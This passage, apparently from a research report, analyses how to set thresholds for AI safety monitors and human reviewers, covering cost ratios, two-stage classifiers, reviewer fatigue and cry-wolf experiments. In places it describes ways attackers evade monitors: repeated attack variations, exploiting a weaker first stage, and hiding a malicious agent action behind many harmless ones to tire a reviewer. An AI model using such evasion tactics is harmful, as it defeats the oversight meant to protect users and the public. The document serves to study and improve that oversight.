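Attackers who adapt cause a different problem, because a score calibrated on past attacks may not hold for new ones. Jawad and colleagues let a simulated attacker try up to 100 variations of each attack and counted a success if any got through. With instructions from an ordinary optimiser, the monitor missed 37% of attacks on a single try and 80% after 40 tries. With the instructions that had the 10% cap, it never missed more than 7%. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded 87% of the time over 100 tries, so variations of the same attack mostly failed together. This is encouraging, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt, and a more inventive one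 could do better.

Widening the forbidden category helps with some of these problems. A monitor can usually recognise a topic more reliably than an intention, and an attacker then has to disguise the topic as well. But the monitor's error rates no longer show how far it leans toward false alarms. A monitor meant to block every biology question makes no false alarms by its own definition when it does so, however many students it blocks. Anthropic's monitor blocked nearly all biology questions when the company launched Claude Fable 5. Narrow categories hide misses in the same way. ShieldGemma, a specialised moderation model whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison.

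### What the alarm sets off

The right threshold depends on the consequences of an alarm as much as on the danger. Suppose that missing a threat does 1,000 units of harm and blocking a harmless user does 1. The monitor should then act when the probability of a threat exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the alarm only triggers a second check that does 0.01 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.01/1,000.01, or about 0.00001, which is 100 times lower for the same threat.

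The first stage of a two-stage monitor should lean hardest toward false alarms, because the second stage can correct a false alarm but never sees a threat that the first stage lets through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the same reason for accepting more false alarms from a first stage that escalates cases instead of refusing them.

The figure of 0.00001 assumes a perfect second check. Suppose instead that it catches a share H₂ of the threats it receives and wrongly blocks a share F₂ of the harmless cases. Letting a case through costs p × C_M on average. Checking it costs

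C_check + (1 − p) × F₂ × C_FA + p × (1 − H₂) × C_M

where the terms are the check itself, the harmless users it blocks and the threats it misses. Checking is cheaper when

p > (C_check + F₂ × C_FA) / (H₂ × C_M + F₂ × C_FA).

If the check catches 95% of threats and blocks 1% of harmless cases, the threshold rises to about 0.00002, still nearly 50 times lower than the threshold for blocking.

There is also an upper threshold, above which blocking a case at once has a lower expected loss than checking it. With these numbers, that threshold is a 1.9% probability of a threat, because the check would miss 5% of threats. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-threshold design, mainly to save computation. A probe passes cases with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Only 8% of cases went to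 the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Misses add up across stages. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of threats and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

False alarm rates multiply instead, because the system blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. The table uses the earlier example of a service with one million exchanges, ten of them dangerous. The single monitor catches 90% of threats and blocks 1% of harmless exchanges. The two-stage system's first stage passes on 99% of threats and 5% of harmless exchanges, and its second stage is the imperfect check just described.

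| | Threats missed | Harmless cases checked | Harmless cases blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| **Single monitor** | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| **Two stages** | 0.6 | 50,000 | 500 | 1,600 |

At these costs, the single monitor is worse than having no monitor, while the two-stage monitor removes 84% of the loss. The two-stage monitor's total miss rate is about 6%, and 5 of those 6 percentage points come from the second stage, so making the first stage flag more would hardly help.

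Second stages differ greatly in how many threats they miss. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), language models reviewed security alerts and closed those they judged harmless. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without closing an alert about any real attack. A model trained on labelled examples removed even more false alarms but dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks that reached it. After further training by reinforcement learning, it dismissed only 4 but removed fewer false alarms. Two safeguards made the system lean toward alarms. The most suspicious alerts went straight to human analysts, and a model could close an alert as "benign" only if its confidence was at least 0.9.

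Computation limits how far the first stage can lean toward false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate total computation as the first stage's computation plus the second stage's multiplied by the share of harmless cases it receives. For illustration, they assume that a first-stage probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the model it guards. If the second stage is as large as that model, passing on 5% of harmless traffic brings the total to 5.1% of the model's computation, and passing on 20% brings it to 20.1%.

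In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, adding a weak first stage sometimes made the whole system slightly more accurate than the strong classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage removed more of the strong classifier's false alarms than of its hits. The researchers warn that this may not hold against attackers, who need only find wording that reliably fools the weaker stage.

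### Unknown and extreme costs

No one knows the cost of a missed request for help with a biological weapon to within a factor of ten. One response is a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the best choice over a range of assumptions. Hu compares moderators by their expected cost per case,

(1 − π) × F + π × λ × m

where π is the base rate, F the false alarm rate, m the miss rate and λ the cost ratio. Hu finds that OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but rarely flags harmless ones, is the cheapest when at most 5% of content is harmful. But Hu compares it only with other models. At every cost ratio where OLMo beats the other five general-purpose models, raising no alarms would be cheaper still. Adding the options of flagging nothing and flagging everything to Hu's error rates gives the following at a base rate of one in 1,000:

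| Cost ratio | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 200 | Flag nothing |
| 200 to 7,200 | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 7,200 to 9,700 | Gemma-2-9B |
| Above 9,700 | Flag everything |

The boundary at 7,200 is unreliable because the two models' miss rates are only about one percentage point apart. But the same model is best over a 35-fold range of cost ratios, so a developer who is confident that their ratio falls in that range doesn't need a better estimate.

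The last row shows the problem with assuming extreme losses. If the assumed loss is large enough, the rule flags every request, however well the monitor distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Blocking every request amounts to withdrawing the service. A developer who keeps offering it must therefore believe that the loss is smaller, that the monitor can assign some requests a negligible probability of harm, or that withdrawing the service would itself do great harm. Arguing about these beliefs directly is better than putting a huge number into the formula.

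A second response is for the developer to fix the highest acceptable false alarm rate and catch as many threats as possible within it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to do this is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios until the false alarm rate reaches the limit. The developer needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful, to set the limit, and doesn't have to estimate the harm from a miss.

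Alfano and colleagues set their false-alarm budget per session rather than per check, because a single false flag can interrupt a whole session of harmless work. If a monitor checks a session 50 times and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of harmless sessions will be interrupted.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose a threshold with a small correction for limited data. With n harmless examples, the observed false alarm rate R must satisfy

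[n / (n + 1)] × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

With 99 examples and a budget of 5%, the monitor may flag at most four. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples and no false alarms. The budget doesn't determine how many threats the monitor catches. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored a model's solutions to math problems with a budget of 30%, using a separate checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while relying on the first model's own confidence caught about half.

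The third response is to cap the miss rate, as Jawad and colleagues do, and accept however many false alarms follow. Both rules imply a cost ratio without requiring anyone to name it. The table assumes the bell curves with a d′ of 2 and gives the cost ratio at which each rule would be exactly right.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Implied cost ratio, 1 threat in 1,000 | Implied cost ratio, 1 threat in 100,000 |
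|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At most 1% false alarms** | 1% | 63% | 70 | 7,000 |
| **At most 10% misses** | 24% | 10% | 1,800 | 176,000 |
| **At most 1% misses** | 63% | 1% | 14,000 | 1.4 million |

A budget suits an alarm that uses a fixed resource, such as analysts' hours. A miss cap suits a danger with an agreed limit and enough test cases to measure the miss rate. If meeting the cap means flagging 63% of harmless traffic, the developer needs a better monitor more than a different threshold. In either case, the developer can check whether the rule is plausible by calculating how many false alarms it implies are as bad as one miss.

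Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on unrelated traffic counted most. This weighting can make sense even when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because harmless requests far outnumber threats. If one request in 100,000 is a threat and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarm rate should count 100 times as much as the miss rate.

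### Costs that designers overlook

Elkan warns that people often measure the entries in a cost table from different baselines. The simple threshold rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In the general rule, the cost of a false alarm is how much more it costs to block a harmless user than to let that user through, and the benefit of a hit is how much more it costs to miss a threat than to catch it.

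That benefit shrinks if a blocked attacker can use a less guarded tool. If 90% of blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, catching a threat prevents a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000, and the threshold for blocking rises from 0.001 to about 0.01. Harmless users may leave too, so the developer loses business, and if one of them later becomes dangerous, the monitor can no longer detect it. A developer has to find out how many people leave before relying on a very low threshold.

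False alarms also do hidden harm by blocking defenders. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, so false alarms fall heavily on people trying to fix weaknesses. If one false alarm in 1,000 stops a defender from preventing a loss of 1,000 units, the average loss from a false alarm doubles from 1 unit to 2, and so does the threshold.

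Much of this harm also falls on people who have no say in the threshold. Two of the models Hu tested flagged a harmless sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents. An overall false alarm rate can hide that one group of users suffers most of the errors, a limitation that Jawad and colleagues acknowledge in their own measure. A developer who would be blamed for a disaster but hardly notices blocked users will set the monitor to raise too many alarms, while one who loses customers to false alarms but leaves the public to suffer the attacks will set it to raise too few.

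The harm also varies from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should refuse a large payment at a lower probability of fraud than a small one. A monitor should likewise have a lower threshold for flagging help with a pathogen than for flagging help with a phishing email.

### Conditions for leaning

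A strong lean toward false alarms makes sense under the following conditions:

- The cost ratio, multiplied by the odds of a threat given the evidence, is above 1 even for the least suspicious case that the monitor flags.
- That remains true over the plausible range of base rates and costs, including costs to people outside the company.
- An alarm prevents most of the harm, instead of sending the attacker to another tool.
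- The response to a false alarm is cheap and easy to reverse, such as a second automated check.
- Whoever or whatever handles the alarms can still recognise the real threats among them, and does so as well after thousands of false alarms as after the first.

An automated second stage can meet the last condition if it has enough computing power, but a human reviewer may not.

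## Models in which the reviewer tires or stops believing alarms

The threshold rule treats the response to an alarm as fixed. Suppose people act on an alarm with probability q, and a false alarm does harm only if someone acts on it. If q is constant, it reduces the benefit and the harm of alarms by the same proportion, so the best threshold stays the same. But if q falls as false alarms accumulate, each false alarm also makes later alarms less useful, so the best threshold rises.

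People may stop believing alarms, depending mainly on what share are false, and may run out of time or concentration, depending on how many alarms there are. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) gave an early model of disbelief, in which people respond to an alarm according to their memory of previous ones. The model weighs the rate of false alarms against lead time, since an earlier warning gives people more time to act.

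### Warnings that people stop believing

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, start from a standard problem in weather forecasting. A community can pay C to protect itself from a storm, or do nothing and lose L if the storm comes. Protection is worthwhile when the probability of a storm exceeds C/L, the cost–loss ratio. If, in Aesop's fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, then C/L is 60/600 and the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%.

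Now suppose that people comply with a warning only with probability q. The expected cost is p × L without a warning and

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

with one. Roulston and Smith average this over many forecasts, assuming at first that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. Let c be the cost–loss ratio and w the threshold for a warning. As a fraction of L, warnings then save on average

q × [(1 − w²) / 2 − c × (1 − w)].

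A higher threshold makes a smaller share of warnings false, so compliance should rise with w. The simplest assumption is that q = w. The best threshold is then

w* = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3.

For the boy, this is 59% instead of 10%. The table applies the model to the prices in the fable.

| | Threshold | Compliance | Average cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warnings** | – | – | $300 |
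| **Villagers always respond** | 10% | 100% | $57 |
| **Compliance equals the threshold** | 10% | 10% | $276 |
| **Compliance equals the threshold** | 59% | 59% | $199 |

Raising the threshold recovers some of the benefit lost to disbelief, but less than half. The model also differs sharply from the simple rule when a miss would be catastrophic. As L grows, the threshold under the simple rule approaches zero, while in this model it never falls below 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK's weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify if everyone responded.

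The 58% depends on the harsh assumption that q = w, which means that, when all probabilities are equally common, nobody responds once half of the warnings are false. The direction of the change depends much less on this assumption. Raising the threshold slightly from its ordinary level hardly affects the benefit of warnings that people obey, because that benefit is at its maximum there. If the same increase makes people more likely to obey, it must help overall.

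Roulston and Smith then make high probabilities rarer and set q = w^λ, where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. With a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, raising the threshold helps most when λ is about 0.2 and high probabilities are common. Raising it from 0.01 to about 0.30 then cuts the average cost by more than half. When high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the gain is below 5%, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give. Dangerous requests to an AI service are rarer than any event in Roulston and Smith's charts, the rarest of which occur about 10% of the time.

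Their model has no memory, although they note that compliance may depend on recent false alarms. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated flood warnings over 1,000 years. In their simulation, public trust rises after each correct warning and falls after each false alarm or missed flood, so a high warning threshold can damage trust too. They found that trust mattered more where floods were infrequent, and that the warning system became more sensitive to trust as forecasts improved.

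Under these rules, a monitor for very rare threats would soon lose all trust. The monitor in the earlier example of a million exchanges raises more than 1,100 false alarms for each threat it catches. To keep trust from falling, each hit would have to raise it more than 1,100 times as much as a false alarm lowered it. An analyst whose job is to read alarms may be more patient than the public, but neither model specifies how much more.

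### A reviewer with limited time

Even a reviewer who believes every alarm can read only a limited number of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that coding agents at the payments company Stripe propose more than 1,300 code changes a week, and notes that producing more changes doesn't increase people's capacity to review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers and the reviewers start approving by reflex.

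A simple model shows what limited time does even without fatigue. Suppose a monitor raises A alarms a day, H of them about real threats, and a reviewer can read K alarms a day and recognises every threat among them. If A is at most K, the reviewer catches all H. If A is larger and the reviewer picks alarms at random, the expected number of threats caught is

H × K / A.

If a reviewer has time to read only K alarms and picks them at random, the expected number of threats caught is K times the precision, which is the share of alarms that are real threats. Lowering the threshold adds cases that are less likely to be threats, so precision falls. Once there are more than K alarms, lowering the threshold further therefore reduces the number of threats caught. If the reviewer instead reads the highest-scoring alarms first, the extra alarms go unread and the number of threats caught stays the same.

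The table applies this to the monitor from the million-exchange example, assuming that its scores follow a bell curve, that ten of each day's million exchanges are threats, and that the reviewer can read 100 alarms.

| False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Threats flagged | Caught, reading at random | Caught, reading by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 13 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.0095% | 100 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
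| 0.1% | 1,007 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 10,009 | 9.0 | 0.09 | 4.5 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags twice as many threats as at 0.0095%, but a reviewer who reads at random catches only one threat every eleven days.

A monitor should therefore pass on its score with each alarm. The reviewer's capacity then sets the effective threshold, so a developer loses nothing by setting the alarm threshold too low. If the monitor answers only yes or no, the developer has to find the threshold that produces about K alarms. Improving the monitor's ranking can also help more than adding reviewers. In this example, doubling the number of reviewers would raise the daily catch from 4.5 to 5.2, while raising the monitor's d′ from 3.6 to 4.6 would increase it to 8.1.

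Reading alarms strictly in order of score isn't always practical, because they arrive throughout the day and some can't wait. It also lets an attacker avoid review by staying out of the top 100. Reading a few of the other alarms at random would give the reviewer some chance of catching such an attacker. If some threats would do far more harm than others, the reviewer should rank alarms by the expected harm prevented per minute of reading, which may differ from the order of the scores.

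In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed how unranked reports can become useless even if the investigators who read them never tire. In the system the paper describes, banks report suspicious transactions to the US government, which fines them for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's evidence is right 80% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, 31% of those it reports are laundering, compared with 3% of the rest. If heavy fines make it report everything, 10% of the reported transactions are laundering, the same share as among all transactions, so investigators learn nothing from the reports about which ones are laundering.

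Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that false alarms also cost the bank money. The model fits US data from the time, when fines and reports increased but prosecutions fell. It fits evidence from Italy less well. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that pressure to report more can also make banks look harder for suspicious transactions.

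Computer scientists call the related problem of choosing which cases an automated system should pass to people "learning to defer". *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that distributes fraud alerts. For each alert, DeCCaF estimates the probability of fraud and the probability that each analyst will judge the alert correctly. It then searches for the assignment that best avoids costly errors while keeping every analyst within a fixed workload limit.

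In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one of the six scenarios, where a miss was 88 times as costly as a false alarm, it did no better than assigning alerts at random, and its predictions of the analysts' errors were no better than chance. The simulated analysts have limited time but never tire, so DeCCaF makes no distinction between an analyst's first and last alerts of the day.

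### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) accounts for reviewer fatigue in the oversight of AI agents. A guard decides whether a coding agent may carry out an action, such as deleting files, or must first ask a person, which Turan calls escalating. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, most of them chosen to be difficult. Of these, 42 were labelled safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest for risk from 0 to 100.

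In Turan's table, the penalty is 50 units for allowing an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, partly because two-thirds of the chosen actions needed a person's approval or a block. Escalating everything gives an average penalty of 0.6 units per action, compared with 14.5 for allowing everything. In ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, the same table would favour escalation much less strongly.

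The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. These figures don't measure how much human reviewers would disagree.

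To represent fatigue, Turan assumes that a reviewer who has already received n escalations recognises a dangerous action with probability

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 escalations, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and levels off at 20% after 65. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the reviewer fails to recognise it. Turan varied the guard's threshold and found the safest escalation rate for three values of C:

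| C | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, more oversight makes the system less safe beyond a certain point. This result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to any data on people. Turan acknowledges this and presents the result as a reason to run a human study.

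The result also requires that reviewers see actions in an order unrelated to their risk. If they saw the highest scores first, they would review any extra escalations last, after the more suspicious actions. Escalating more would then never let more dangerous actions through, even with the same fatigue curve. The order seems to have affected Turan's figures too. With C = 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the queue, the formula gives about 51% at full escalation instead of 57%. Someone who reviews requests from many agents can often sort the queue, but the reviewer of a single coding agent can't if the agent has to wait for each answer before it continues, as it usually does.

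Turan's reviewer also works alone and never recovers. Extra staff or rest could remove the problem without changing the threshold. If five reviewers shared the 125 actions equally, each would handle 25, and with C = 25 the formula implies that they would catch every dangerous one. The true catch rate would be lower, because even fresh reviewers make mistakes.

The rate at which attention declines matters just as much. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Suppose this decline was steady and continued at the same pace. A reviewer who tired like this and checked all 125 of Turan's actions would catch just over 70% of the dangerous ones. At an escalation rate of 64%, the same reviewer would catch no more than that, even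 if the guard was perfect and all 80 escalated actions were dangerous. With a realistic guard, escalating everything would be safer. Reading mammograms is a different task from approving an agent's commands, but the comparison shows that fatigue has to be fairly severe before extra oversight does harm.

An attacker could exploit severe fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind a series of harmless ones. Turan simulated this with C = 25. When the guard escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions, because the reviewer was already tired. When the guard escalated 26%, no attacks got through until the attacker had used about 100 harmless actions. This second result depends on the simulation's assumption that the malicious action is always escalated. A higher threshold tires the reviewer less, but it also makes it easier for the malicious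 action to avoid review.

### Adjusting to the reviewer's workload

If fatigue is predictable, a system can take it into account when deciding which cases to pass on. FALCON, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, keeps count of the cases a person has already handled. Their simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, and then their accuracy after n cases follows

accuracy = b + (m − b) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n₀)))

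where m is their peak accuracy, b the level they eventually sink to, n₀ the point of fastest decline and k its steepness. FALCON uses reinforcement learning to choose between the AI and the person for each case, within a limit on how many cases the person receives. It learns to save the person's early, accurate judgements for cases where they help most.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on image classification, averaging accuracy over different divisions of work between the AI and the person. When they trained each method for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON's lead over its best rival was 0.8 percentage points with experts who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. It also beat its rivals when the simulated experts followed the mammogram curve. But FALCON gives all errors equal weight, so it doesn't address how far a monitor should favor false alarms over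 missed threats. It also assumes every case is equally tiring, although a reviewer probably spends more effort on an ambiguous alarm than on an obvious one.

Factors other than the number of alarms also reduce a reviewer's capacity. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for submarines that would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and the number of nearby vessels. The system would hold back low-value security alerts when the crew is busy. It would lower the threshold for raising alerts when the submarine's external communications are active, because an attack is then more likely. The proposal includes regular reviews of alerts that the system would otherwise handle by itself, to keep the crew from approving its decisions automatically. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system, and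 they call the link between such data and reviewers' performance a hypothesis.

### What would test these models

All of these models need a measured curve of how reviewers' responses change. For AI agents, a researcher could hide known dangerous actions in a realistic stream of requests, randomly assign reviewers to receive few or many escalations, and record the share of dangerous actions they catch at each point in the session. That would replace Turan's assumed r(n) with a measured one. Findings from related tasks may not be enough, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that researchers have rarely tested whether results about people reviewing an AI's suggestions also hold when people review its autonomous actions.

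The study should separately vary the number of escalations and the share that are dangerous. If reviewers' hit rate falls only when they receive more escalations, the remedy is shorter shifts or more staff. If it falls when a larger share of escalations are false alarms, even though the total stays the same, only better precision will help. The researcher should also record how often reviewers reject harmless actions, because a falling hit rate alone doesn't show whether their response bias or their sensitivity has changed.

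## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms

Turan had to assume how quickly reviewers stop responding to alarms, but psychologists have measured this, usually by giving students a demanding computer task along with an unreliable alarm. They call the decline in response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, a term that goes back to Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms.

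Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

Matching, or responding to alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both errors do equal harm, a person who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

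Later experiments suggest that few people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 56 students to inspect containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Average response rates rose with that share, from about 16% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the top two. But most individuals responded either to almost all alarms or to almost none. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all.

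Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, saw the same split develop over time. Their 41 students had an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. The average share of alarms that students obeyed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. By then, 16 students obeyed almost every alarm without checking, and 15 almost never did. An average response rate is therefore a poor predictor of how any one reviewer will respond.

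Ignoring alarms was often the right choice in these experiments. Students tested by Manzey and colleagues gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error, so they scored best by ignoring alarms that were true less than half the time. This is the ordinary threshold rule when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic. A developer who sets a monitor's threshold on the assumption that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm needs reviewers who make the same assumption. Manzey and colleagues suggest that operators in dangerous settings should have binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots do for collision warnings.

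### When people can check an alarm

In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check whether an alarm was true before responding. They varied how long a check took and how much other work the students had. The last column describes the groups in which only 10% of alarms were true.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check | Other tasks | Usual response at 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
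| **1** | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignored the alarm |
| **2** | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| **3** | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| **4** | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignored it |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true. When 70% were true, they made the right decision on 82%, because they often obeyed these more reliable alarms without checking. Making the check slower changed little. Adding another task brought the effect back, but only at the lowest precision. When 30% of alarms were true, even students with the extra task usually checked.

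Checking took time from other work. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, students completed about 19% fewer arithmetic tasks in the second experiment than in the first.

The students also leaned toward obeying alarms, although the points system treated both errors equally. They accepted a 10% risk of obeying a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one. Error management theory would predict this. Manzey and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the chemical-plant story may have made misses seem worse and that people generally prefer acting to doing nothing.

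These results are encouraging for AI monitoring, but the conditions were favourable. A check took seconds and gave a certain answer, whereas an analyst may read the record of an AI agent's session and still be unsure. Precision in these experiments was also much higher than a monitor for rare threats can achieve. The lowest was 10%, over 100 times that of the monitor in the million-exchange example. Tests of AI tools use high precision too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which tests an AI aid for sorting suspicious emails, planted enough errors to measure their effect on analysts' trust, but 80% of the aid's alarms were true.

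### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use automation, distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. An analyst who has seen many false alarms should therefore still trust a monitor's silence, especially since a monitor set to raise alarms more readily misses fewer threats.

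In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid to warn them of these failures, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid gave 32 false alarms and missed nothing, while a fourth group's aid missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms.

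Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed failures. They also detected failures less well than students with no aid (a d′ of 2.0 against 3.0), and they relied on the aid less. When it was silent, they followed the target worse than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Misses reduced only how much students relied on the aid.

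In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for ten system failures. Two groups had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

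| | No aid | Perfect aid | More false alarms | More misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures detected, low workload** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Failures detected, high workload** | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| **Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload** | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| **Share of time looking at the gauges, low workload** | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose aid gave more false alarms took four times as long to look at the gauges after an alert as pilots whose aid missed more failures. The false-alarm group also spent about twice as much time watching the gauges during quiet periods as pilots with a perfect aid, so false alarms seem to have made them trust the aid less even when it was silent. When the pilots were busy, both unreliable aids were worse than no aid.

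The comparison between the two unreliable aids is less certain. Each group had about ten pilots, and the difference between 42% and 58% is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In both studies, the researchers told participants beforehand which error their aid would tend to make. Participants had only three false alarms to learn from in a whole experiment, so the warning may have caused part of the distrust.

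Another objection is that Dixon and colleagues' aids made only one kind of error, so students may have reacted to the contrast between a perfect signal and a poor one. False alarms were also easier to notice than misses. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler) removed both features. In it, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each image, and were shown after every trial whether their answer was correct. In two groups, 90% of green cues were right, while red cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. In the remaining two groups, the figures for red and green were reversed.

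The researchers measured trust as a change in response bias. Compliance was how far a student's threshold c fell after a red cue, and reliance was how far it rose after a green one, both compared with trials without cues. Less accurate green cues did not affect compliance, but less accurate red cues reduced reliance, and students whose red cues were right only 75% of the time did not rely on green ones at all. Yet their aid missed slightly fewer targets than the aid with more accurate red cues (about 8% against 11%, calculated from the cue accuracies). The asymmetry can therefore occur without extreme settings or hidden misses.

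Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their first experiment, students trusted the green light whenever it was usually right, however many false alarms the red light gave. When students could check, they checked none of the green lights if 98% were correct, but about 40% of them if 93% were correct. However, faults were also more common in the 93% group, so the missed faults may not be the only cause of the extra checking.

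In all of the experiments, false alarms made people respond more slowly or less often to alarms. The results differ on whether false alarms also make people trust the system less when it raises no alarm, and none of the experiments shows that false alarms always do more damage than misses. In practice, the difference in damage may be larger than in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, because an analyst sees every false alarm but may never learn of a miss.

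### Fewer alarms or more informative ones

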